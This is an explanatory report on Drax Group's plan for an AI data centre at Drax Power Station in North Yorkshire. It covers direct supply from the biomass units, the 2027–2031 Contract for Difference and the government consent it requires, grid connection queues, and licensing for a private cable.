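# Supplying the Drax data centre directly from Drax power station

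## The data centre plan and the power station

Drax Power Station, near Selby in North Yorkshire, is the largest power station in Britain. It burned coal for most of its life and now burns mainly wood pellets. Its owner, Drax Group, wants to host a data centre on the same estate to train and run AI models. Data centres normally buy their electricity from the public network, and this one would do so at first. In later stages, the station's generators would supply it directly. Most of the hard questions about the plan concern these later stages.

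### The announcement of 3 November 2026

Drax announced the plan to the stock market together with Brookfield, a large Canadian infrastructure investor, and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, which has its headquarters in the UK. Stan (2026) reported in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* that a joint venture would supply the money. Brookfield's partner in that venture is Qai, which belongs to Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority.

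According to Drax's project page, *Enabling the UK's digital future*, the parties signed an agreement to develop a partnership, under which they would jointly develop, deliver and operate the data centre. The agreement does not commit any of them to build it. According to a secondary account, Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026), Drax brings the land, power and planning work, Radiant handles design and finds the customers, and Brookfield and Qai bring capital and operating experience.

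Brookfield estimates that the whole project could attract more than £20bn of investment, including computer chips, with £2.5bn of it in the first phase. These figures work out at roughly £20m to £25m per megawatt of planned capacity. The partners have not committed the £20bn. Drax's share price rose 8.5 per cent on the morning of the announcement, according to Hunt (2026) in *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre*.

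### Three phases and two kinds of supply

The phases differ in size and in where their electricity comes from. Grid supply, which the industry calls "front of the meter", means that the data centre draws its power from the national transmission network. If all four of Drax's generators stopped, the data centre would still have power because power stations and wind farms elsewhere would make up the difference. Direct supply, or "behind the meter", means that electricity goes from the station's generators to the data centre without passing through the public grid. With this arrangement, the data centre would lose power when the generators stopped, unless it had another source.

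| Phase | Capacity | Electricity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up to 100MW | Grid supply | From the first quarter of 2028 |
| Two | Up to 500MW in total, or a further 500MW (accounts differ) | Direct supply under a long-term contract | 2028 to 2031 |
| Three | More, to a total above 1GW | Direct supply | After 2031 |

Phase one would therefore be a large but otherwise ordinary grid customer, despite being beside a power station. Its electricity would come from whatever mix of generators was running across Britain at the time, so Hunt's headline description of the data centre as "powered by burning wood" fits only phases two and three.

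The size of phase two is unclear. Drax gives an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW of capacity between 2028 and 2031", which most readers would take as a running total. Stan's and Hunt's accounts of Drax's stock-exchange statement, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, instead treat the 500MW as an addition. The investor site Investegate also gives "an additional 500MW" in its summary of the statement, but software wrote that summary and it deserves little weight.

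The statement can be read to mean that the campus will reach either 500MW or 600MW by 2031. If phase one stays on the grid, direct supply would provide 400MW of the smaller total or 500MW of the larger. The larger total seems more likely, because two journalists reporting on the statement understood it that way and 500MW is also the most that Drax may ask to send to a data centre under its next support contract. That contract runs from April 2027 to March 2031 and requires the government's consent for any such supply. The larger total is also the more cautious assumption because it puts a heavier load on the station.

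The word "capacity" is also ambiguous, though this matters less. Stan and Nexithon Technologies both refer to computing capacity, which may count only the computers. If so, the site would draw somewhat more than 100MW or 500MW, because cooling and power conversion also use electricity.

The published plan has changed over the past year. Will Gardiner, Drax's chief executive, wrote in *New deal with the Government provides the foundations for Drax Power Station* that the station could power a data centre once Drax had met its obligations to the government. In its later annual report for 2025, Drax (2026) described a possible data centre of about 100MW and an ambition to pass 1GW after 2031. The November plan puts a large block of direct supply before 2031, while the support contract is still running, so the same four generators would serve the contract and the data centre in the same years.

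### The station

Drax has four wood-burning generating units of about 645MW each, which together can produce about 2.6GW. Drax can run each unit independently, so the station can operate with one on and three off. The estate covers more than 1,000 acres and already has cooling systems.

The station's grid connection is larger than its present generators need. Drax counts a further 1.3GW of grid access on top of the 2.6GW, giving a total of about 4GW. The extra capacity dates from when the station burned coal in six units, four of which Drax converted to wood and two of which it closed. The company wants to use the connection to import power for phase one. The Chemical Engineer's *Drax to open first data centre and scale back pellet production* reported that infrastructure from the coal years would let the data centre do this. The 4GW is the size of the connection, not the amount of electricity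 available to computers, and the station can generate only 2.6GW.

Megawatts measure power, the rate at which electricity flows, while megawatt-hours measure energy, the amount that flows over a period. A 100MW data centre running at full power uses 100MWh in an hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours it would use 876,000MWh, or about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours). A 500MW data centre would use 4.4TWh a year, and a one-gigawatt data centre 8.8TWh. These are upper limits, since data centres seldom draw their full rating all the time.

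How much the station itself produces in a year is surprisingly awkward to pin down:

- Argus Media reported that 5TWh would be 43 to 52 per cent of Drax's biomass output in recent years, which implies somewhere between 9.6 and 11.6TWh.
- The law firm that advised Drax on its support contract, Slaughter and May (2025), put the station's share of UK electricity in the previous year at 5 per cent. The UK generates a little under 300TWh a year, so that share comes to about 14TWh.
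- In a trading update in September, Drax (2026) listed 15.2TWh of contracted sales for 2026, a total that includes some hydro and gas.

These figures measure different things, and the Argus comparison may draw on years when the station generated less. About 14TWh is the better guide to its recent annual output. A 1GW data centre running at full capacity would use more than 60 per cent of that.

The load factor is a plant's output over a period as a share of what it would produce at full power throughout. Four 645MW units running at full power all year would generate 22.6TWh, so an annual output of 14TWh is a load factor of 62 per cent.

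The case for the data centre rests largely on the coming fall in the power station's load factor. Drax announced on 5 November 2025 that it had signed the support contract for the years after March 2027 (*Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement*, 2025). Nexithon Technologies puts the output under that contract at about 6TWh a year. If Drax generated nothing else, its load factor would be about 27 per cent, equivalent to little more than one unit running all year. Drax quotes Gardiner on the appeal of "existing and underutilised generation capacity", which the station should have plenty of from 2027. But it is less clear than the annual totals suggest that Drax could call on that capacity at every hour when a data centre needed it.

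Part of the difficulty is that the station is valuable to the grid because it is dispatchable, meaning that its operators can raise or lower output on request. On a still, dark January evening, wind farms and solar panels produce very little, even if demand is high, but Drax can start another unit if it has warning and fuel. A data centre supplied directly would instead need steady power from the same units day and night.

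### What is still missing

Drax says phase one needs planning permission, along with regulatory and network approvals from the government and the relevant agencies. It also needs an acceptable tenant, which in practice means a company willing to sign up for 100MW of computing. The partners still have to negotiate commercial agreements among themselves and with others, and then each must take a final investment decision, which formally commits its money. Radiant intends to secure its main customers before construction starts, but the partners had named none when they announced the plan.

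Phases two and three are further off. On its page, Drax describes the 100MW as a target and everything beyond it as an "ambition".

The date for phase one has slipped. In December 2025 Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025) reported that the data centre could be operating by 2027, though Drax had not yet applied for planning permission. In its September update, Drax was still preparing the application and hoped to submit it "in the coming months". Nexithon Technologies wrote on 5 November that this work was continuing and that public consultation should begin that month. The target is now the first quarter of 2028, less than seventeen months after the announcement. By then Drax and its partners would have to win consent, sign a tenant, commit the money, build the halls and install the machines. Some of this can overlap, and a site with a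 grid connection and cooling has a head start, but early 2028 still looks optimistic for a project without a planning application.

### The failed bid for an AI Growth Zone

Drax had hoped for more government help than it has received. In AI Growth Zones, the government offers data centre developers better access to power and support with planning. The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, the regional body under the elected mayor, David Skaith, led a bid for zone status that included the Drax site, working closely with the University of York. When Skaith announced the bid in June 2025, he spoke of a path to the world's first carbon-negative data centre. That would have required equipment to capture the station's carbon dioxide and store it underground, which Drax has not installed.

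The government rejected the bid. In *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone*, Harrison-Broninski (2026) reported the decision on 7 October 2026, four weeks before Drax presented its new partners. The news had first come out in August, when Sarah Thompson, a pro-vice-chancellor at the University of York, told students campaigning against the university's part in the bid in a letter that Drax was "no longer under consideration as a site for the Growth Zone". The Stop Burning Trees Coalition, which opposes burning wood for power, claims some of the credit in Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, a petition against the new partnership.

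The rejection does not prevent Drax from building. A data centre outside a zone can still apply for planning permission and a grid connection in the usual way, but it loses the speed and official backing that a zone offers. The British Data Centre Covenant, which the Chancellor, John Healey, later announced in the Budget at the end of October, may partly replace these benefits. Hunt reported that data centres judged critical would get the grid connections they need if they passed tests on local investment, jobs and water supplies, and that some could generate power on site while they waited. According to Nexithon Technologies, Drax says its plan meets the criteria. However, the allowance for on-site generation seems to be aimed at a temporary gap, whereas Drax wants direct supply under a long-term contract.

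### The November trading update

Drax had an obvious opportunity to say more on 23 November 2026, three weeks after the announcement. Its *Notice of Capital Markets Day* listed a trading update and an afternoon presentation to investors for that day. *Drax broadens energy generation portfolio as demand expected to soar* (Rahman, 2026) covered the update that morning, before the presentation began, and did not report a tenant, a planning application or an investment decision.

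The update set new targets for adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of £800m to £900m in 2029 and more than £1bn in 2031. Drax bases the 2029 target on its existing portfolio and on investments it has already committed to. The data centre has no final investment decision, so the 2029 target presumably does not depend on it, even though phase one should have been running for a year by then and phase two should be under way.

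## The 2027–2031 support contract and the consent Drax needs

Phase two of the data centre would take power from Drax's generators while Drax was still receiving public money to run them. The money will come through a Contract for Difference (CfD) with the Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC), the government-owned body that manages such contracts. A CfD tops up a generator's income when the market price of electricity is below an agreed level. Until the contract ends in March 2031, Drax needs the government's consent for any direct supply.

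### Why the government wanted the contract

Drax's present subsidies end on 31 March 2027. Shanks (2025), the energy minister, gave Parliament two main reasons for replacing them. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances and plans Britain's electricity system, had advised that the station was important to security of supply from 2027 to 2031. In the government's central projections, Drax, running much less than before, would also cost billpayers less than the alternatives, including gas-fired power stations.

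Shanks said the contract would save £170m a year in subsidy compared with using the capacity market, in which the government pays power stations to be available when needed. He told a Commons committee in a note that the alternative would have been to buy about 2.2GW there, roughly what the government expects Drax to provide dependably. Carbon capture played a smaller part in the decision. Shanks saw a possible role for it at Drax but thought it too far off to be the main reason for a contract starting in 2027.

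He said the old arrangements had allowed Drax "unacceptably large profits". They also paid the station to run about two-thirds of the time, even when wind and solar power were plentiful. The government expected the new contract to halve the subsidy and save each household nearly £6 a year.

The government justified the subsidy by arguing that Drax would lose money at market prices and, without support, would most likely close its biomass units permanently. The Subsidy Advice Unit (2025), part of the Competition and Markets Authority, reviewed this justification in July 2025. It found the security-of-supply argument clear, but wanted better evidence that closure was the most likely outcome. It also suggested explaining why Drax's earlier statement that it could operate without subsidy from 2027 no longer held.

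This disagreement matters for the data centre because if Drax loses money at market prices, it has little reason to generate more than the subsidised amount unless a customer will pay above the market price.

### The outline terms and the signed contract

Much of the public detail comes from the heads of terms, an outline agreement from February 2025 that was not legally binding. Pocklington (2025), then the most senior civil servant at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), sent a summary of it to the Commons Public Accounts Committee that March. When Drax announced the signed contract in November, it reported "no significant changes", so the outline's percentages and thresholds are probably still right, but public accounts of the signed contract do not include all of them.

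| Term | Heads of terms, February 2025 | Public accounts of the contract signed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike price, 2012 money | £113/MWh | £109.90/MWh |
| Supported output | Up to a 27% annual load factor | About 6TWh a year |
| Minimum output | 22% over the year, with separate figures by season | Seasonal minimums for the station and for each unit |
| Profit sharing | 30% above £160m a year, 60% above £210m | A share of profits above set thresholds |
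| Data centre | Absent from the government's summary | Drax may ask to supply up to 500MW |

The price fell because of the exchange rate. Drax planned to buy most of its wood from the United States, so the outline let the price move with the pound-dollar rate until the parties signed. The government tightly limited any increase but set no limit on a reduction. Drax expected its earnings to stay about the same because its fuel would also be cheaper.

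Under the outline, individual units had no minimum output in summer, but Slaughter and May's description of the signed contract refers to a minimum for each unit in both summer and winter. The parties may have changed the term, or the law firm may be counting zero as a minimum.

### How the top-up works

The strike price is the income per megawatt-hour that the contract is meant to secure for Drax. The £109.90 is in 2012 money and rises with consumer prices, so Drax will receive well over that amount. Pocklington's summary equated £113 in 2012 money with £155 in 2023–24 money. At the same rate, the signed price is about £151.

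The second number is the reference price, which stands in for the market price. Before each summer and winter begins, the LCCC averages the prices at which traders have already been buying electricity for that season. This average stays fixed until the season ends. If the reference price is below the strike price, the LCCC pays Drax the difference on every supported megawatt-hour.

Suppose the reference price for a winter is £80. The top-up is then £71, whatever happens in the market afterwards. Drax still has to sell its electricity, and what it earns depends on when it does so:

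- On a windy night when power sells for £40, Drax receives £111 in total, well short of the strike price.
- On a still evening when power sells for £150, it receives £221.

The contract supports only a limited amount of output, so Drax earns most by saving that output for expensive hours, which tend to be when the grid is short of power. The £80 is illustrative but close to what the government's figures imply. The Subsidy Advice Unit gave an official estimate of £470m a year in support, which over about 6.1TWh is a top-up of £77 per megawatt-hour at the higher strike price then planned.

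Drax may also have to pay money back. NESO's *Contracts for Difference (CfD)* explains that in an ordinary CfD, the generator pays back the difference when the market price exceeds the strike price. Slaughter and May describe Drax's contract as based on the version used for renewables, so the same rule presumably applies. With a reference price of £170, Drax would owe £19 on each supported megawatt-hour.

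A data centre's constant demand is a poor match for the contract, which gives Drax a reason to stay off on windy nights and run at high output on still evenings.

### The cap and the floor

The generation cap is the most output that can earn support in a season, and the generation floor is the least that Drax must produce. The outline expressed both as load factors. The station's 2,580MW could produce 22.6TWh in a year, so the annual cap of 27 per cent is 6.1TWh and the floor of 22 per cent is 5.0TWh.

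The annual percentages are averages of very different seasonal ones. Treating each season as half a year, in which the station could produce at most 11.3TWh, gives these amounts:

| Limit | Load factor | Output over the season | Equivalent constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter cap, station | 38% | 4.3TWh | 980MW |
| Winter floor, station | 33% | 3.7TWh | 850MW |
| Winter floor, each unit | 22% | 0.6TWh | 140MW |
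| Summer cap, station | 16% | 1.8TWh | 410MW |
| Summer floor, station | 11% | 1.2TWh | 280MW |
| Summer floor, each unit | 0% | None | None |

In summer Drax can meet its obligation with less than half of one unit's output. Winter is much tighter, with only about 0.6TWh between the floor and the cap. The four unit minimums add up to 2.5TWh, and Drax can choose which units produce the remaining 1.2TWh of the station's winter floor.

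Under the outline terms, Drax pays 35 per cent of the season's reference price for each megawatt-hour it falls short of a floor, or £28 in the example above. If it fell a tenth short of its winter floor, it would owe about £10m and forgo some £26m in top-ups, which a company of its size could bear. The government nevertheless saw the floor as a way to make it harder for Drax to sell its wood to someone else when Britain needed the electricity.

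### Capacity, penalties and termination

The outline terms also require Drax to maintain each unit's contracted capacity, expected to be 645MW, and to demonstrate every winter that the unit can reach that level. This requirement is separate from the floor, so a unit could produce plenty of electricity over a winter at 500MW and still fail the capacity test.

A failed test leads to a further shortfall payment, and failing in more than one winter gives the LCCC the right to terminate. It gains a similar right over an individual unit whose output falls below 75 per cent of the unit's minimum in more than one season. Pocklington's summary is slightly inconsistent about the 75 per cent threshold, because its closing list of termination rights mentions only missing the minimum. If the summer minimum for a unit is zero, the right could arise only from winter shortfalls, and the contract covers four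 winters.

The LCCC can also end the contract for other serious breaches, including repeated and material breaches of the rules on sustainable wood. Shanks (2026), in *Drax Power*, confirmed in March that the signed version contains this right. If the LCCC used it, Drax would owe a termination payment. With one year left, the outline sets this payment at about the level for ending a one-year capacity market contract, and it is higher if more time remains.

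Drax would get some relief for events outside its control. The outline includes a disruption to the wood supply that makes replacement fuel uneconomic, and a catastrophic failure of more than one unit lasting over nine months. The relief cannot exceed Drax's profit for the year, so it would be worth least when the company was doing badly.

### Profit sharing

If the station earns more than expected, Drax returns part of the excess to the LCCC. Under the outline terms it keeps everything up to £160m of profit a year. It then gives back 30 per cent of the next £50m and 60 per cent of anything above £210m. The government's summary includes two examples:

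- A profit of £200m is £40m above the first threshold, and 30 per cent of that is £12m.
- A profit of £300m yields £15m from the first band and £54m from the £90m above it, making £69m.

The final bill depends on profits over all four years, so a poor year can presumably offset a good one. The mechanism does not depend on high electricity prices. The Subsidy Advice Unit's report originally implied that it did, but a correction at the end removed that condition.

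The published thresholds do not make clear whether income from a data centre counts. The unit described the mechanism as applying to Drax's "total returns", which suggests that it might. If it does, a lucrative direct supply deal before 2031 would send some money back to consumers. If not, Drax could keep the whole gain from capacity that public support had helped to maintain.

### The request to supply 500MW

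The data centre option was public within days of the signing. Drax (2025) said in a factsheet that the final agreement kept open "future options for power-BECCS and data centres". Power-BECCS is electricity generation from biomass with carbon capture. The Chemical Engineer reported the 500MW limit.

The clearest official account is *Drax Power* (Shanks, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question in January 2026. Shanks explained that Drax must ask permission to supply a data centre from its biomass units between 2027 and 2031. DESNZ would work with the LCCC to assess the request "on its merits", taking account of security of supply, value for money and sustainability. Stan reported the same three considerations after the November 2026 announcement, but described the government and the LCCC as deciding together, whereas the minister's wording gives DESNZ the main role in the decision.

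These "tests" are less exact than the word suggests. Shanks did not specify a threshold for meeting any of them, say how much weight each would carry, or mention a deadline for a decision. Drax has a right to ask for consent, but it has very little basis for predicting the answer.

The department would probably have to consider the effects on consumers, security of supply and sustainability. For consumers, the main issue is whether support payments would end up subsidising a private customer's electricity. On security, the government has lowered its capacity market target by 2.2GW because it expects Drax to be available, and 500MW is almost a fifth of the station's capacity. Sustainability may be the easiest of the three for Drax to argue, at least formally, because Shanks said that the contract's stricter rules on wood apply however the electricity is supplied, though this would not reassure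 critics who doubt those rules.

Drax does not seem to have requested the consent by January, when Shanks wrote of what would happen "should such a request arise". Stan's report in November still described the consent as necessary for the plan.

### Whether direct supply counts as output

The value of any consent depends heavily on whether electricity sent straight to the data centre counts towards the cap, the floor and the capacity test. The accounts given by ministers, Drax and its lawyers leave all three points open, so they should be treated as unresolved until someone has checked how the signed agreement and its terms and conditions define metered output. The Low Carbon Contracts Company's *Guidance and Publications* lists both documents, which were posted on 1 December 2025.

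Metering is unlikely to be the obstacle. The UK Government's *Private Network CfD Agreement*, a standard form for generators with customers on their own site, provides for separate meters to record the electricity those customers use. This suggests that the LCCC could distinguish power supplied to the data centre from power exported to the grid, though Drax's contract has its own terms and may treat a data centre differently.

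At a constant 500MW, the data centre would use 4.4TWh a year, or about 2.2TWh in each season.

If direct supply counts under the contract, Drax could collect top-ups all summer without sending anything to the grid, because the data centre would use more electricity in summer than the entire 1.8TWh that can earn support. In winter, the data centre would account for 2.2TWh of the 3.7TWh floor, leaving Drax obliged to generate only 1.5TWh for everyone else. The government seems unlikely to agree to this, because consumers would be paying for dependable winter power and getting much less of it.

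If direct supply does not count under the contract, Drax would have to produce the data centre's 4.4TWh on top of its obligations to the grid. Its total annual output would be about 9.4TWh at the floor and 10.5TWh at the cap, a load factor of up to 46 per cent. The station can comfortably produce that much over a year.

The minimum for each unit would still be hard to meet. A unit that sends 500MW to the data centre has 145MW left for the grid. If it ran at full power all winter, its grid output would be 22.5 per cent of its capacity, barely above the 22 per cent minimum, and even a short stoppage would take it below. Drax would probably have to share the data centre's load among several units during the winter, or accept a shortfall payment on one of them.

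The capacity test should be easier to pass. If the test measures everything a unit generates, a unit already supplying 500MW to the data centre needs to add only 145MW for the grid. If it measures only what reaches the grid, Drax would have to supply the data centre from another unit during the test. Either way, a pass would prove that the unit can reach 645MW, but not that all 645MW would be available to the grid on a cold evening.

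The government could also attach rules to its consent on how directly supplied power counts under the contract. It might, for example, agree to direct supply on condition that none of that power earned a top-up or helped Drax to meet the floor. That would be the obvious bargain, although neither side has described one.

### Does the contract really end constant running?

In February 2025 Shanks told Parliament that "When renewable power is abundant, Drax won't generate", and that the contract's design would guarantee this. That is difficult to reconcile with the announcement to investors nine months later in which Drax advertised an "Opportunity for unrestricted merchant generation above collar". Merchant generation is output sold without support payments, and the collar is the range between the floor and the cap.

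Drax is right on the published terms. The cap limits how much generation the LCCC will support, and Drax may generate as much as it likes beyond that at its own expense. Only the economics of running the station could guarantee that it stays off on windy days.

The economic argument is fairly convincing for ordinary sales to the market, because the government's model shows Drax losing money at normal prices. It is weaker for evenings when prices are high. The strike price has to cover all the station's costs and a return, but the price of an extra megawatt-hour above the cap has to cover only fuel and other running costs. Drax may well find some hours when this extra generation is profitable. These would mostly be hours when Britain was short of power, so the extra generation would do little to undermine what ministers wanted.

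A data centre operator, by contrast, would pay for electricity through the night and windy weekends under a long-term contract, so at least one unit would have to keep running. When the outline terms came out, Argus Media suggested that Drax's output could exceed the supported amount because the company was still pursuing data centres and carbon capture. At a load factor of 46 per cent, the station would run less than it does today but far more than at the 27 per cent Shanks described to Parliament.

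Direct supply on this scale would therefore break the minister's assurance without breaching the cap. The consent requirement gives the government a say in whether it happens. The 27 per cent cap does not limit how much wood Drax can burn, though the way ministers presented the contract made this easy to misunderstand.

### What a refusal would stop

A refusal would prevent the data centre from drawing power directly from the biomass units before the end of March 2031. Phase one could still go ahead, because it would use the grid. The campus might also grow beyond 100MW on grid power if its connection allowed.

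It is less certain whether Drax could sell to the data centre through the grid. Companies often buy electricity from a particular power station under contract while taking it from the public network. Shanks first described the permission as covering any supply "to a data centre from their biomass units", which might include such a deal. He then said that without permission the site could not draw power "directly", which suggests a narrower rule. On the narrower reading, Drax could run a unit all day and sell the output to the data centre through the grid as merchant generation, without permission under this clause. The data centre would then pay the usual network charges, and the government would lose much of its control over whether the unit runs constantly.

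A refusal would also matter less the later phase two starts. Drax does not plan to start it before 2028, so a refusal would delay direct supply by about three years. If construction slipped to 2030, which is quite possible for a project with no planning application yet, the delay would be closer to one year. Drax's partners might rather wait than accept difficult conditions for such a short period.

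The consent requirement ends on 1 April 2031, along with the cap, the floor, the winter capacity test and the profit sharing. Drax could then supply a gigawatt directly without permission under this contract, although planning and other approvals would still apply. Drax would also lose the top-up. If the government is right that the station cannot cover its costs at market prices, the data centre's payments would have to make up much of the difference, unless ministers agreed to a new contract with its own conditions.

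Drax and the government have described very different futures for the station after that date. Gardiner told Bloomberg (quoted in Stan) that phases two and three would secure the station's place in the energy system "for another 50 years". Shanks told Parliament that burning biomass without capturing the carbon "is not a long-term solution". Consent for phase two would formally cover only the years to 2031, but granting it would be odd if the government wanted the wood-burning to stop soon afterwards.

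## Connecting the data centre directly to the generators

The data centre would be on the same estate as Drax's generators and could receive their power through either the public network or a private cable. The choice affects which permissions the partners need and what happens when a generator stops.

### The two routes and their meters

A unit of this size typically generates at a little over 20,000 volts. A transformer raises this to 400,000 volts (400kV), and the power then passes a meter and enters National Grid's substation beside the power station.

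In phase one, the data centre would take its electricity from the network. More transformers would lower the voltage, and a second meter would record what the data centre drew. While the power station's units were running, much of that electricity would come from them, because current flows mostly along the paths of least resistance. Market records would still show Drax selling to the network and the data centre buying from it.

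A private cable would run to the data centre from a point between the generators and the station's export meter. That meter, at the boundary with the public network, would then record only the difference between what the generators produced and what the data centre used. A separate meter on the cable could measure the data centre's use for billing.

The table compares the readings for one 645MW unit and a 500MW data centre, ignoring the power that the station itself uses.

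| State of the unit | Grid supply, two meters | Direct supply, one boundary meter |
|---|---|---|
| Full power, 645MW | 645MW out, 500MW in | 145MW out |
| Reduced to 500MW | 500MW out, 500MW in | Nothing |
| Stopped | 500MW in | 500MW in |

The net effect on the network is the same in both columns. If a generator fails suddenly at full power, both arrangements cause a 645MW swing, provided the data centre stays on. But with a shared meter, up to 500MW of demand is not recorded as imports. Britain charges many network costs and policy levies on metered imports, and avoiding these charges accounts for much of the commercial appeal of direct supply.

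Nexithon Technologies describe phase one as grid import "managed by Drax". If that means the power would arrive through Drax's own equipment, the data centre would still need separate metering for its power to count as grid supply. In that case Drax would also be carrying electricity to a customer, so some of the licensing questions about phase two could arise in phase one.

### From exporting to importing

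Six 645MW units would produce 3.9GW, so Drax's 4GW of grid access is almost certainly the old coal station's right to export. Transformers and lines can carry power both ways, and a power station already imports a little to run pumps and fans when its units are off, but a right to import hundreds of megawatts is separate from the right to export. The network companies have to check that they could keep supplying the data centre if a circuit were out of service, whereas for a power station they check that they can carry its output away.

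The owner of a connection requests this kind of change through a Modification Application under the industry's Connection and Use of System Code. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, warns that a project still waiting to connect may lose its place in the queue if it switches to data centre use this way. This does not apply to Drax's generators, which are already connected, but the new import capacity may well have to queue.

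Stan reported that Drax was already working with the grid operator to repurpose what is presumably this spare access. The first 100MW is only 2.5 per cent of the connection's design capacity, so the wires at the site are unlikely to be an obstacle. The wider network or the paperwork could still be one.

Drax's partners may also have to choose a voltage. According to Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026), large customers in England and Wales have traditionally received a lower-voltage connection, because the network companies assumed they would want someone else to step the power down. NESO has recently asked some customers waiting to connect whether they would like a high-voltage connection instead. If the partners accepted one, they could build their own substation, but they might then need a transmission licence.

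### The queue for large connections

Contracted demand in the queue tripled from 41GW in November 2024 to 125GW in June 2025. Britain's peak demand in 2025 was 45GW. Ofgem counted about 315 data centre projects in the queue, totalling 73GW.

A 500MW data centre would be one of many large projects seeking a grid connection. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, used the same consultation to count 40 projects of at least 500MW, totalling 31GW. Only about 2GW of data centres are connected today.

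Joining the queue has been easy for large customers. They have had to show only that they are "ready", whereas a new power station must also show that it is "needed", as techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* explains. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed two further requirements for data centres.

The first is a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt requested, for projects of 40MW or more. Developers would provide security for the fee when they accepted a connection offer and get it back when the site was energised. At those rates, phase one would need security of £24m to £71m, and a request for 500MW would need £119m to £356m.

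A developer that withdrew would forfeit the security, and one that reduced its request would pay for the megawatts it gave up. This would discourage Drax and its partners from reserving a gigawatt of import capacity before they had customers for it. At a site with both generation and a data centre, the data centre fee would apply only to the capacity requested for the data centre. A directly supplied data centre would seem to owe nothing if it had no import rights, but it would need the full security if it reserved enough import capacity to back up its full demand.

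The second proposal would set milestones requiring developers to show a credible customer for the computing, orders for electrical equipment that takes a long time to make, and the financial and technical ability to finish. A project that missed these milestones could lose its place. The customer test would be difficult for a project without a tenant.

Ofgem planned to decide on both measures later in 2026. It proposed exempting projects due to be energised within six months of the fee's introduction. Phase one is due in early 2028, so it would be exempt only if the fee began in the second half of 2027 or later, or if the project was energised earlier than planned.

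The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* proposes to prioritise projects of strategic national importance by reserving future capacity for them and giving them capacity that other projects release. In a policy paper on AI Growth Zones, the government promised that the zones would benefit from both mechanisms, "amongst other strategically important projects". Drax lost the clearest route to priority when its bid failed, but it might still qualify as one of these other projects. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that central government would choose the strategic projects. Ministers could therefore influence the plan through both the queue and the consent that Drax needs under its support contract.

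The rules may also change while the partners are building. According to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026), the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 gives the government and Ofgem streamlined powers to alter industry rules and connection arrangements until December 2028. That period includes the planned start of phase one and the year when phase two might begin.

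### Licences for a private cable

Section 4 of the Electricity Act 1989 makes it an offence to generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity without a licence or an exemption. Drax's generation is already licensed. The private cable and the sale of electricity through it raise separate licensing questions, and the answer for the cable depends on its voltage.

In England and Wales, the Act treats lines above 132kV as high voltage. A network made up wholly or mainly of such lines is a transmission system, and one made up wholly or mainly of lines at 132kV or below is a distribution system.

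The current in a three-phase cable is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three. At 132kV, 500MW needs about 2,200 amps. That is too much for a typical single circuit, but several in parallel could carry it across an estate. A gigawatt would need about 4,400 amps at 132kV, or 1,400 at 400kV. Phase two could therefore plausibly stay within the distribution rules, but engineers would have more reason to use a higher voltage for phase three.

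The Electricity (Class Exemptions from the Requirement for a Licence) Order 2001 exempts networks that serve only non-domestic customers from needing a distribution licence, with no limit in megawatts. A private network at 132kV or below that feeds only the data centre should therefore qualify, even at 500MW. The owner would still have duties under Schedule 2ZA of the Act, which gives customers on exempt networks a way to buy from another supplier. A long contract would reduce the commercial risk this poses to Drax, but its lawyers would still have to consider it.

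**Supply.** The same order lets small suppliers sell up to 5MW of their own generation without a licence, but phase two would use a hundred times that much. The order also exempts on-site supply that meets certain conditions, such as where the electricity is generated and which wires carry it. The partners would have to check whether their ownership structure and use of grid backup meet these conditions. If they did not, a licensed supplier could sell the electricity, and Drax Group already owns one that serves businesses. The need for a supply licence is therefore unlikely to stop the project, though using a licensed supplier could mean paying some of the levies that Drax's customer hoped to avoid.

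**Transmission** is the harder case. Ofgem explains that the owner of high-voltage assets must currently apply for a transmission licence or ask the Secretary of State for an exemption. The standard licence was written for large networks and is a poor fit for a data centre's substation. Ofgem considered publishing its interpretation of the "wholly or mainly" test, but concluded that this would not give lenders enough certainty and could not cover every project.

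Ofgem is instead developing a licence for independent transmission owners and planned to consult on it in autumn 2026. The government may also add a class exemption, so that qualifying projects would not have to apply individually. Neither was certain to be ready by the time the partners had to order transformers for phase two.

Ofgem also describes several typical layouts. In one, a single customer has generators behind its own meter. In another, the customer and the generators share a private substation, and the generators also sell to the market. Drax would be closer to the second because its units must keep serving the grid under the support contract. A third party, or a company set up and owned by the connected businesses, could own the shared equipment. If Radiant brought in several tenants with their own connections, the site would resemble another layout, which has multiple customers,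 and the partners would need rules on who loses power first.

*The Energy Nexus* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists that kind of priority among the points to settle for a private network, along with outages, reserved capacity and changes to old grid connections. It recommends looking early at former power sites because their connections may help developers avoid the grid connection queue. Drax has that advantage, although its generators are still in use.

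### Why the data centre would keep a grid connection

The units supplying the data centre would have to stop for maintenance as well as for faults. Without a grid connection, they would also have to follow every change in the computers' demand. AI work can make that demand rise and fall quickly, and a large steam turbine on its own would have difficulty keeping the frequency steady. With a shared grid connection, the rest of the British system absorbs most of these changes.

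The partners can choose how much of that help to secure:

- **Firm import rights** would entitle the data centre to draw its full demand from the grid at any time, barring exceptional faults. This suits a tenant best, but Drax would have to obtain up to 500MW of import capacity for a supply it hoped rarely to use.
- **Interruptible rights**, which the industry calls "non-firm", would let the network cut the supply in agreed circumstances. They may come sooner, because the network companies need not finish every upgrade first.
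- **Backup plant on the site** could be gas engines, turbines or diesel generators, with batteries to cover the first seconds or minutes. The data centre could then manage with smaller import rights, at the cost of building and maintaining a second power station.

Other Drax units could provide part of the backup. If two units were running below full power and one failed, the other could pick up some of the load through a shared private substation. A cold unit could not supply power quickly.

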